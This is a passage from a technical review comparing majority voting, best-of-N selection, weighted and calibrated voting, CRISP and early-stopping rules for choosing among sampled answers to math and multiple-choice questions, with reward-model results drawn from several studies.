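Kuang and colleagues tested seven process reward models on problems from MATH, with 32 answers per problem from each of five generators. Their detailed results, which cover five of the reward models, depend heavily on which one selects the answer.

| Selection rule | Mistral 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
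| Majority voting | 51.3 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Best-of-32, Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 49.5 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Best-of-32, Qwen-PRM-7B | 53.7 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 61.8 |
| Best-of-32, Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 54.2 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Best-of-32, Llama3.1-DS-8B | 51.3 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 59.0 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Best-of-32, Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 54.2 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 65.3 |

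The Skywork row should be compared with a different baseline, because the paper reports voting for that row at 65.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.1% for DeepSeek-7B, which raises the voting average to 59.2%. Voting ignores the scores, so its accuracy should not depend on the reward model. The Skywork results for those two generators therefore probably come from different answers. For the other three generators, the baselines agree, and the Skywork model beats voting by 2.9, 4.7 and 9.4 points.

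With the same problems, selection rule and number of samples, one Qwen reward model loses to majority voting with every generator and the other always wins. Neither the highest-score rule nor the accuracy of the vote can explain that difference. These problems come from MATH's training set, which developers often use to train reward models, so best-of-N may look better here than it would on new problems.

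Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on seven test sets. They trained two reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had each choose among eight answers. The one trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 64.9%, against 66.2% for voting. The other, trained on automatic labels, averaged 67.6%. For its training data, the researchers kept only the solutions where a language model agreed with the automatic labels about where the error was. The two training sets also differed in size, so the result doesn't show that cleaner labels alone caused the gap.

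### Easy test sets leave little to win or lose

Zhang and colleagues compared twelve reward models, each choosing among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Nine did worse than voting on average. The table orders the test sets by the gap between voting and coverage, which is the most any selection method could gain over the vote. The last two columns give the largest loss and largest gain by any reward model.

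| Test set | Voting | Coverage | Gap | Reward models ahead of voting | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 98.1 | 1.4 | 10 of 12 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| College Math | 47.8 | 52.6 | 4.8 | 4 of 12 | −1.6 | +1.8 |
| MATH | 87.1 | 92.0 | 4.9 | 4 of 12 | −4.1 | +1.6 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 8.0 | 3 of 12 | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| Minerva Math | 41.2 | 49.3 | 8.1 | 3 of 12 | −6.3 | +4.8 |
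| OlympiadBench | 44.4 | 59.6 | 15.2 | 3 of 12 | −6.2 | +5.5 |
| MMLU STEM | 73.8 | 90.5 | 16.7 | 3 of 12 | −7.2 | +7.3 |

The reward models do best against voting on GSM8K, the easiest set, and most of them lose on OlympiadBench, where voting is wrong more often than right. This seems to reverse the pattern that Li and colleagues found, but the leads on GSM8K are small. A lead of 0.2 points is about three of the 1,319 test questions.

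The number of samples accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. If a generator has a 99% pass rate on a question, eight sampled answers will all be correct 92% of the time, and then no reward model can choose a wrong one. With 128 answers, the chance that all are correct is only 28%. An experiment with eight samples therefore misses most of the errors that a reward model could make on very easy questions.

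The GSM8K figures also put an upper bound on how often the reward model overturned a correct vote. Skywork-PRM-7B, the process reward model that missed 43 of the 246 easiest MATH-500 questions in Li and colleagues' experiment, scored 97.3% on GSM8K, 0.6 points above voting. It could have corrected a wrong vote on at most 1.4% of the questions, which is the gap between voting and coverage, so it overturned a correct vote on at most 0.8%.

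Outside GSM8K, the size of the gains and losses follows the gap between voting and coverage more closely than it follows difficulty. College Math is hard for this generator, but voting comes within five points of coverage, and no reward model gains or loses as much as two points. MMLU STEM is much easier but has the widest gap, the largest loss and the largest gain. A wide gap usually means that the samples disagree, so there are more questions where a good reward model can correct the vote or a poor one can make it wrong.

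Two features of the tests may make process reward models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores of every process reward model, but they found that models trained on labels from a generator's continuations choose better when only the last step's score counts. Each of those scores already estimates the chance of finishing correctly, so multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. The tests also grade only the final answer, so a process reward model loses a point for rejecting a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, even though it is meant to catch such flaws. When people checked the generator's correct answers by hand, they found flawed reasoning more often on harder problems, so this penalty should grow with difficulty.

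### The same reward models on a different generator

A good reward model for one generator can be a poor one for another. The clearest evidence comes from the contest experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where the same 72-billion-parameter AceMath reward model beat majority voting on answers from Qwen3-1.7B without thinking but lost to it on answers from Qwen3-8B with thinking.

Stronger generators also make voting more accurate, so the reward model could do worse relative to voting without getting worse at choosing answers. To separate the two effects, the table compares each method with a single random sample. It shows how much of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage each method closed, calculated from the published accuracies. The first number is for voting and the second is for best-of-8 with the larger reward model. A score of 0% means the method did no better than a random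 sample, and 100% means it chose a correct answer whenever one was available.

| Generator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 30% / 69% | 37% / 59% | 25% / 40% | 37% / 52% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 67% / 22% | 40% / 18% | 46% / 50% | 18% / −4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 65% / 54% | 66% / 2% | 15% / −15% | 53% / 1% |

Voting gained more with thinking on in most cases, as expected when the generator is right more often. But the reward model also got worse at choosing answers. It achieved between 40% and 69% of the possible improvement on answers written without thinking. On answers written with thinking, it achieved less than 25% in six of eight cases, and in two of those it did worse than a random sample.

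Results on HMMT 2025 show that difficulty alone doesn't determine which method wins. Qwen3-1.7B with thinking has a pass rate of only 22.8% on that contest. The reward model should have an advantage on problems this hard, but it scored 22.0%, below both voting (26.7%) and a single sample. Without thinking, the same generator has an even lower pass rate on AIME 2024 (11.8%), and there the reward model beat voting, 26.3% to 18.1%. HMMT 2024 is a partial exception in the other direction, since the reward model narrowly beat voting on the smaller generator's thinking answers. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one or two unusual problems can change these figures considerably.

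### Were the answers unfamiliar?

Another possible explanation is that the AceMath reward models were never trained on answers like these. They came out in 2024, before Qwen3 existed, so their training data can't have included its thinking-mode solutions. If a reward model was trained on only one style of solution, its scores for another style may be unreliable, regardless of the problem's difficulty.

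Kuang and colleagues' results support this reading, but they also show that a reward model can still beat voting when the generator was trained to reason at length, as the two DeepSeek generators in their table were. The reward model trained on PRM800K lost to voting by 9.1 and 5.8 points on DeepSeek answers, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 points on the other generators' answers. Qwen-PRM-7B beat voting by 8.4 and 7.9 points on DeepSeek answers, but by only 2.0 to 2.6 points on the rest.

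Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, found a similar split on MATH-500. They reported single-sample accuracy and best-of-N accuracy averaged over five sample sizes from 8 to 128, but no voting baseline. A reward model trained only on PRM800K's step labels improved on a single sample by 0.7 to 13.6 points for five generators. For the sixth, a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model, it scored 46.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single sample. On the same generator, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 62.4%. Adding such outcome labels to the step labels raised the first reward model's score to 59.9%.

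Gan and colleagues point out that PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake in a solution, which could explain this. A reward model trained on those labels learns little about the steps that follow a mistake. Generators trained to reason at length often correct their own mistakes, so a reward model that treats a solution as wrong from the first error onwards would reject many correct answers.

Unfinished answers are another possible cause. A pass rate of 51.6% on MATH-500 is surprisingly low for that generator, since the ordinary Qwen3-8B scores about 96% in thinking mode with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Many of the responses may have reached a length limit before giving an answer. In Kuang and colleagues' table, the larger DeepSeek model also has a lower voting accuracy than the smaller one, which would make sense if it reached the limit more often. A reward model that looks for mistakes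 could give an unfinished solution a high score because none of its steps is wrong.

Unfamiliar answers therefore explain the contest results better than difficulty alone does. But the unfamiliar part may be the solution's style or its corrected mistakes, rather than the rare final answers Li and colleagues emphasise.

### Verifiers that reason before scoring

Ordinary reward models produce a score directly. A reasoning model can instead check each step in writing before giving its verdict, which might make it less dependent on the style it saw in training. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this approach with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, not to score solutions. They scored 83.7 and 83.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. The best dedicated process reward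 model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3.

The researchers then compared three ways of choosing among the two models' own answers to AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a Chinese olympiad from 2024: voting, best-of-N with the 72-billion-parameter process reward model, and best-of-N with each model judging its own solutions. They used 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples for each model and exam, making 24 comparisons.

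The dedicated reward model beat voting in two comparisons, lost in five and tied in seventeen. With 64 samples, it matched voting on all three contests for both generators. Elsewhere, almost every difference was a single problem. The dedicated model did much better than the AceMath model did with Qwen3's thinking answers, and it didn't get worse as the number of samples grew.

Self-judging beat voting in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied with it in the other 11. The gains were small. With 64 samples, self-judging got four more correct answers than voting out of 156 attempts across the two generators.

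On the hardest problems, self-judging was close to useless. For one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B marked 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 were. DeepSeek-R1 marked 39 of its own solutions to the same problem as correct, and 10 were. Feng and colleagues conclude that the stronger model judges itself more reliably, but R1 also produced more correct solutions, 19 of 64 compared with QwQ's 3. For both models, a solution marked as correct was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random from all 64.

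Combining the results for the listed hard problems gives a fairer comparison. About 2.3% of QwQ's solutions were correct, compared with 3.4% of those it marked as correct. For R1, the figures were 11.9% and 18.3%. For both models, solutions marked as correct were about one and a half times as likely to be correct as the model's solutions overall, so the two models' judgments were about equally informative.

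Verifiers of this kind are also more accurate on problems they can solve themselves. DeepSeek-R1 judged ProcessBench solutions correctly 82% of the time when it could solve the problem and 69% of the time when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model, the figures were 73% and 31%. When a model can solve a problem, its most common answer will often be right, so voting would usually succeed without a judge.

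### Questions on which the vote fails

Reward models should improve on voting most where voting is weak, and one test outside mathematics shows this fairly clearly. Kuang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer multiple-choice questions in eleven subject groups, sampling 16 answers per question and scoring them with VersaPRM, a process reward model built for many subjects. Best-of-16 averaged 57.0% and voting 54.6%. Most of the advantage came from law (45.3% for the reward model against 35.8% for voting) and philosophy (50.5% against 42.4%), the two subjects where voting was least accurate. In the five subjects where voting scored above 60%, the differences ranged from −1.2 to +2.0 points. Each subject had only about 100 test questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

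Voting can do worse than a single sample on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. The author fixed the main predictions before analysing 151 of the 198 questions, and the rates on those 151 were similar.

These percentages are less surprising than they sound, because the backfire rate is close to the vote's error rate, which was 63.1% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama. A vote over all the samples for a question can't be less accurate than a single sample if it is right, but if it is wrong, it is less accurate whenever at least one sample was correct. The few points of difference between the two rates come mostly from questions that the model never answered correctly.

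Even a reward model that scored answers at random would do better than voting on more than half of these questions. The gains Li and colleagues found at their hardest levels are therefore weak evidence that the reward model can identify correct answers, unless the answers it chose were also more accurate than a single sample.

### Agreement doesn't reveal which questions to skip

A system that could recognise the questions on which voting fails could use a reward model for those and voting for the rest. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested the obvious signal, agreement among the samples, and found it a poor guide. The rule was to draw eight samples and return the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise to vote over all 64. This saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy, which was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for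 always using the full vote. Choosing the best sample size for each question would have given 48.6% and 44.0%, although those figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to pick the best size and to measure its accuracy.

Each model's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct on only 52.5% of questions. For Llama it was correct on 28.6%, a lower rate than when its samples mostly disagreed.

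The entropy of the generator's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain it was while writing, also failed. Averaged over a response of about 600 tokens, entropy mostly reflects how predictable the prose is, because only one of those tokens is the answer. At the answer token itself, the generator was almost fully confident, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. Across all the questions, it was slightly more confident in correct samples than in incorrect ones. But choosing an answer requires comparing samples for the same question, and among those there was no detectable difference.

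An earlier version of the paper blamed both failures on a general mismatch between confidence and correctness. The current version withdraws that account and leaves the failure of agreement unexplained. A calculation by Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, offers a partial answer. On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are lucky guesses, and no signal from the generator can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance c of guessing correctly,

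K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

The best any confidence signal can do at ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one is then

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Applied to the GPQA results, with four options and single-sample accuracies of 27.3% and 34.2%, this gives limits of about 0.56 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen. Llama's accuracy was so close to chance that agreement had almost nothing to detect. But random guessing can't explain why the samples agreed so strongly on wrong answers. If a model guessed evenly among four options each time, three-quarters of 64 samples would almost never match. Those must be mistakes that the model makes repeatedly.

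### Reasoning makes mistakes more alike

Althoubi investigated one source of repeated mistakes by switching the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off. The model's weights stay the same, so differences in size or training can't affect the comparison. The study used eight samples per question on five test sets and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

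Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a, and the sum is over all the different wrong answers. If six samples are wrong, and four give the same answer while the other two each give a different one, C is 12/30, or 0.4.

Thinking raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, so the increase isn't only because the questions missed with thinking are harder. Several of the differences were too uncertain to mean much alone, so the main evidence is that they are all in the same direction.

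Voting should do worse when wrong samples agree more often, because a repeated wrong answer can win. But thinking also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting gained about a quarter of the possible improvement over a single sample for both the reasoning and the non-reasoning models in the study.

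Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed on GPQA. They can't explain the original result, because neither model in that study had a thinking mode. They may still make agreement less reliable for reasoning models, whose agreement scores separated right from wrong answers slightly less well when thinking was on.

### Which predictions hold

If reward models fail on answers unlike their training data, their training and the choice of generator should both matter. Changing the reward model reversed the result in Kuang and colleagues' tests, and changing the generator reversed it in Zhao and colleagues'. The narrower claim that reward models overrate rare wrong answers has less support. With thinking on, wrong answers agree more often, which should leave fewer rare ones to overrate, but AceMath's selections were worse. This is only weak evidence against the claim,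 because rare mistakes were still common. Even with thinking on, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to the same AIME problem differed from each other about three-quarters of the time.

If the highest-score rule were enough to cause the failure, every imperfect reward model should eventually lose accuracy as samples are added. Yu and colleagues found this decline on GSM8K with reward models that were small or built for general conversation. Feng and colleagues found no decline up to 64 samples with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, though a strong reward model might still decline beyond that. In Kuang and colleagues' detailed results, four of the five reward models beat voting on average with 32 samples.

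The accuracy of the vote only partly explains when reward models beat it. If it were the full explanation, reward models would win on hard questions and lose on easy ones regardless of their quality. The results for the law and philosophy questions and for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking fit that pattern, but those for OlympiadBench and HMMT 2025 don't. On OlympiadBench, voting was right only 44.4% of the time, yet nine of twelve reward models did worse. The vote's accuracy also can't explain why AceMath chose worse than chance on two contests, or why the PRM800K model did so on the DeepSeek generator's answers.

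The evidence would be stronger if researchers matched questions by pass rate across generators. They could take one set of questions that a generator answers correctly 80% of the time with thinking and another that it answers correctly 80% of the time without thinking, then give both sets of answers to the same reward model at several sample sizes. Voting would start from the same pass rate in both sets, so a difference between them would point to how the answers were written or the kinds of mistakes in them.

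## Methods that add scores to votes

Weighted voting returns the answer whose responses have the largest total score, so both the votes and the scores affect the result. Newer methods build on this rule by changing the weights or how the generator produces responses.

### When votes outweigh an inflated score

An answer's total is the number of responses that give it, multiplied by their average score. Suppose the correct answer appears n₁ times with an average score of r₁, and a wrong answer appears n₂ times with an average score of r₂. If all scores are positive, the correct answer has the larger total when n₁r₁ is greater than n₂r₂. Dividing both sides by n₂r₁ gives

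n₁/n₂ > r₂/r₁

The correct answer therefore wins if its advantage in votes, as a ratio, is larger than the wrong answer's advantage in average score. (Li and colleagues give the same condition in an appendix, but a misprint there has the wrong answer winning when the condition holds.)

On an easy question with 128 samples, the correct answer might appear 96 times and a wrong answer 3 times. The wrong answer would win only if its average score were more than 32 times as high as the correct answer's. Even if the reward model gave all three wrong responses a perfect score of 1, the correct answer would win with any average score above 0.03125.

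The same arithmetic works against the correct answer on hard questions. If the correct answer appears 6 times and a wrong answer appears 60 times, the correct one wins a weighted vote only if its average score is more than ten times as high. Suppose a reward model gives every correct response 0.9 and every wrong one 0.3. Best-of-N would return the correct answer, but weighted voting would return the wrong one, because its scores add up to 18 and the correct answer's add up to 5.4.

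Scores that differ little have even less effect. If every score lies between 0.5 and 1, weighted voting can overturn the vote only when the leading answer has less than twice as many votes as another answer.

### Weighted voting in practice

Kuang and colleagues compared weighted voting with best-of-N on 300 MATH-500 questions, drawing 112 samples per question. The table shows accuracy averaged over their five generators, which was 53.3% for majority voting.

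| Reward model | Best-of-112 | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 48.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 49.4 | 53.9 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 50.1 | 54.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 54.2 | 56.8 |

Best-of-N did worse than majority voting with three of the five reward models. Weighted voting did better than majority voting with all five, though by less than a point with three of them. Including votes most clearly limits the harm from a poor reward model when Llama3.1-Mistral-8B scores Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers. In that case, best-of-N trailed majority voting by 11.3 points, while weighted voting trailed it by only 1.3. Including votes can also reduce the benefit of a good reward model. With Qwen-PRM-7B, weighted voting scored 1.8 points below best-of-N.

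Four of these five reward models had beaten voting on MATH training problems with 32 samples. Best-of-N may have done worse here because there were more samples, or because the questions didn't come from MATH's training set.

In a separate test on MATH-500, the researchers replaced the reward model with a generator's own estimate of whether each response was correct. Choosing the response with the highest estimate got 36.7% of the questions right. Majority voting and weighted voting both got 61.3%, so combining the estimates with votes avoided the large loss from using the estimates alone but did not improve on majority voting.

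A reward model that loses to majority voting can still improve it when its scores weight the votes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* with process reward models that learn only from whether complete solutions are correct. These models score a step by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under a reference model. The researchers trained four versions with different objectives and tested them on MATH-500 with three generators. Two versions failed to beat majority voting when they chose the single highest-scoring response (best-of-N), but both beat it when their scores weighted the votes. One of these two ranked third of the four in best-of-N but was the most accurate in weighted voting.

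Best-of-N accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful a reward model's scores will be in a vote. The two versions that gained most were trained on individually labelled solutions, and the other two on pairs. This may partly explain the larger gains, because adding up scores requires a consistent scale, which training on pairs doesn't provide. The two versions that gained most also had the lowest best-of-N accuracy, so they had the most room to improve.

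Weighting also helps when there are very few samples, because it can break ties. When a question has only two responses and they disagree, the vote is tied, and any informative score is better than choosing arbitrarily. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 with two samples per question, and reports 70.0% for majority voting and 72.7% for weighted voting.

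Adding scores to votes helps only if the scores help distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. A model's confidence can match its accuracy across a whole test set even if it ranks the model's responses to each question badly. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting votes by a generator's confidence in its own responses changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.5 points compared with a plain vote, depending on how the generator had been trained.

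### CRISP

Li and colleagues built weighted voting into a longer procedure called CRISP (Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing). They designed it to address the three problems they had found: losses on easy questions, inflated scores for rare wrong answers, and excessive diversity in the search.

1. The generator writes 16 responses at a temperature of 0.7.
2. If all 16 have the same final answer, CRISP returns that answer and stops.
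3. Otherwise, it groups the responses by final answer, normalises their scores and adds up the scores in each group.
4. It takes the highest-scoring response from the group with the largest total. With a process reward model, it also takes the best response from the group with the second-largest total.
5. The generator writes new responses that continue from the opening steps of the chosen ones. The settings are 8 new samples per round with an outcome reward model and 4 with a process reward model.
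6. CRISP adds the new responses to the old ones and repeats the grouping and scoring, for up to three rounds in all. The reused opening gets one step longer each time.

Unlike tree search, CRISP has the generator finish every solution before the reward model scores it. The table compares CRISP's results on MATH with those of the other methods, in percentages. Voting and best-of-N used 32 samples.

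| Generator and reward model | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Weighted voting | Tree search | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, process | 64 | 61 | 60 | 71 | 76 |
| Llama3.1-8B, outcome | 57 | 47 | 53 | 43 | 49 |
| Llama3.1-8B, process | 57 | 62 | 62 | 57 | 67 |

With the process reward model, CRISP was the most accurate method for both generators. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, it scored 67%, against 62% for the next best methods. Over five repeats of the Qwen2.5-3B comparison, CRISP averaged 76.8%, tree search 71.4%, weighted voting 68.6% and best-of-N 65.2%. CRISP's worst run (75%) was better than tree search's best (73%), so its lead in this setting is unlikely to be luck.

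The outcome reward model gave much worse results with Llama3.1-8B. CRISP scored 49%, eight points below a plain vote and four below ordinary weighted voting. On GSM8K, the same combination scored 89%, while voting scored 91%. Adding a reward model can therefore lower the score even with CRISP.

Reusing opening steps may have contributed to that loss. If the group with the largest total has a wrong answer, the new responses begin with the opening steps of a solution that led to it, and many will probably repeat the mistake. Their scores then increase the wrong answer's total. Beam search can also make a rare mistake common, though CRISP reduces this risk by choosing the group before the response.

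The ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of CRISP at a time, shows where most of the improvement comes from.

| Version | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73 | 78 |
| Without early stopping | 72 | 76 |
| Without grouping by answer | 71 | 75 |
| Without reusing opening steps | 64 | 72 |

Early stopping and grouping, the parts aimed at easy questions and rare wrong answers, add only 1 to 3 points each. Differences this small could be chance variation between runs, since five runs of CRISP ranged from 75% to 78%. Reusing opening steps adds 6 to 9 points, but this gain doesn't isolate the effect of a second round of sampling, because the version without reuse built solutions step by step, as tree search does.

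The GSM8K results also suggest that CRISP helps mainly on harder questions. With Qwen2.5-3B and the process reward model, CRISP scored 96% and voting 83%, so CRISP was right and voting wrong on at least 13% of the questions. In the researchers' breakdown by difficulty, voting missed only 2 of the 387 GSM8K questions in the two easiest levels. Tree search and beam search both scored 95%, so most of the gain over voting didn't require CRISP. The published CRISP results are totals across all difficulty levels, so they don't show whether CRISP removed the losses on easy questions.

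CRISP saves computation when questions are easy. On GSM8K, it used an average of 3,499 tokens per question, compared with 6,340 for best-of-N. On MATH, the two used almost the same number. CRISP still took about 55% longer than best-of-N on both sets because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Stopping when the samples agree

CRISP's stopping rule protects only the very easiest questions. At a pass rate of 99%, all 16 responses will be correct 85% of the time. That falls to 19% of the time at a pass rate of 90% and 1% at 75%. CRISP would almost never stop early on the MATH-500 questions where the process reward model lost most to voting, which the generator got right seven or eight times out of ten.

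A looser rule would cover more of them. Li and colleagues tried stopping when the samples contained at most four different answers and returning the most common one. Accuracy rose from 90% to 92% on GSM8K but fell from 73% to 70% on MATH. They recommend looser limits for easier tasks, though the accuracies at the limits in between don't follow a steady trend.

Other methods draw responses gradually and stop once the leading answer is far enough ahead. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes two such rules. Adaptive self-consistency (ASC) estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up. If all n responses so far agree, the estimate is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, so four identical answers meet a 95% threshold.

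A stricter rule, PPR-1v1, limits the chance of stopping on an answer that isn't the generator's most common one. With five possible answers and a limit of 5%, it requires ten identical responses. Neither rule checks whether the most common answer is correct, and samples often give the same wrong answer to a hard question.

These rules save many samples on easy questions with almost no loss of accuracy. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi et al., 2025) compared them with a vote over 16 samples. ASC matched the full vote's accuracy on GSM8K (94.2%) with an average of 5.0 samples and on MATH-500 (81.2%) with 7.4. On GPQA Diamond, it averaged 12.4 samples and was 1.9 points less accurate than the full vote.

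Agreement among samples can also determine when to use the reward model. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, proposed returning the most common answer if at least half the samples give it, and otherwise using best-of-N. If more than half the samples are correct, this rule always returns the correct answer, whatever the reward model's scores. This prevents the loss to majority voting on easy questions, but the rule can't correct a wrong answer that most samples give.

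Their other rule always uses both votes and average scores. It rescales the vote counts of the candidate answers so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, does the same with their average scores, and adds the two. In the ten-sample example from the start of this report, the correct answer, 12, gets 1 for votes and 0.54 for its average score. The overrated 9 gets 0 for votes and 1 for its average score, so 12 wins. But if there are only two candidate answers and the less common one has the higher average score, each gets a total of 1 and they tie, even if the votes are 127 to 1.

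Han and colleagues tested both rules on MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a modified version of GSM8K, using up to 128 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both rules did better than voting and best-of-N with all three reward models. On MATH-500, voting was reliable when the correct answer appeared more than 60 times in 128 samples. Best-of-N still made some mistakes on those questions, and both new rules made fewer. The rule that adds the two signals also got more questions right when the correct answer appeared between 20 and 40 times.

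Neither rule helped when voting was much worse than the reward model. With GPT-4o as the generator on GSM-Plus, two of the three reward models did much better than voting, and combining them with the votes did not improve results further.

### Letting low scores count against an answer

In ordinary weighted voting, a response with a score of 0.1 still adds 0.1 to its answer's total. Many bad solutions can therefore outvote a few good ones. Kuang and colleagues allow low scores to subtract from the total instead. Their linear form gives a response with score p the weight

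w = p − b

and their logit form gives it the weight

w = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[b/(1 − b)]

In both forms, a response with a score of b has no effect, and one with a lower score counts against its answer. The logit form gives more weight to scores close to 0 or 1. The researchers choose b by trying a range of values on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the value that gives the highest accuracy. They call this calibration and repeat it for each pair of generator and reward model, because a score of 0.6 may be a good sign for one generator's solutions and a bad sign for another's.

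Suppose ten responses share a wrong answer and score 0.4 each, and four give the correct answer and score 0.9 each. Ordinary weighted voting picks the wrong answer, with a total of 4.0 against 3.6. With b at 0.6, each response that scores below b lowers its answer's linear total, so the wrong answer gets −2.0 and the correct one wins with 1.2.

Negative weights can also bring back the failure on easy questions. In the ten-sample example, the seven correct responses have an average score of 0.70 and the one overrated response has 0.93. With b at 0.7, the linear total is 0 for the correct answer and 0.23 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer wins. It wins whenever b is above about 0.66 in the linear form or 0.64 in the logit form.

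The formula for the optimal weight, derived earlier, suggests that this danger is greatest on easy questions. With five candidate answers and a pass rate of 0.9, a response should count against its answer only if its score is at least 36 times as common among wrong responses as among correct ones. At a pass rate of 0.2, any score that is more common among wrong responses should count against the answer. The best b is therefore lower for easy questions than for hard ones, so a single value chosen for a mixed set may be too strict on the easy ones.

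Calibration nevertheless raised overall accuracy. The table gives averages over five generators on MATH, with 32 samples per question and 1,000 questions for calibration. The last column shows an upper limit that no real system could reach, because its weights were set using the correct answers to the test questions.

| Reward model | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Calibrated voting, logit form | Upper limit |
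|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

Calibration improved on ordinary weighted voting mostly for answers from the two DeepSeek generators. The PRM800K reward model gained almost nothing from it. With the other four reward models, calibration added between 3.5 and 6.1 points on the DeepSeek answers and at most 1.7 points on the other generators' answers. With three of those four, best-of-32 also had its largest leads over voting on the DeepSeek answers. The scores evidently contained information that ordinary weighting did not use.

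The researchers also measured how much computation calibration saved across all 35 pairs of five generators and seven reward models. On average, calibrated voting overtook ordinary weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation on MATH (about 12 samples instead of 32) and 21.3% on MATH-500 (about 24 instead of 112). These savings make the advantage look larger than the accuracies do, because weighted voting improves very slowly at high sample counts. On MATH-500 with 112 samples, calibration changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 points for the five reward models reported in detail.

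Plain voting still won in some cases. On Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500, it scored 61.3%, compared with 59.4% for the logit form and 60.2% for the linear form, both using the Llama3.1-Mistral-8B reward model. Either form can closely approximate a plain vote, because a low enough b gives nearly every response the same weight. These losses may therefore come from choosing b with only 100 calibration questions.

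The benefit extends beyond mathematics and doesn't require calibration questions on the subject being tested. In the multiple-choice test with eleven subject groups, the logit form averaged 58.8%, compared with 57.7% for ordinary weighted voting. It still averaged 58.2% when calibrated on one subject and tested on the others.

*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) offers another possible reason for negative weights. A reward model may make some of the same mistakes as the generator, so subtracting its scores could cancel an error already in the votes. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it on a process reward model.

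### A weighted vote that stops early

Confidence-Guided Early Stopping, or CGES, combines negative weights with early stopping. Aghazadeh and colleagues treat each score C as the probability that the response is correct. With K candidate answers, a response adds

log[C(K − 1)/(1 − C)]

to its answer's total. This is the logit form of calibrated voting with b fixed at 1/K. CGES converts the totals into probabilities and stops when one answer passes a chosen threshold or when it has used all the samples allowed.

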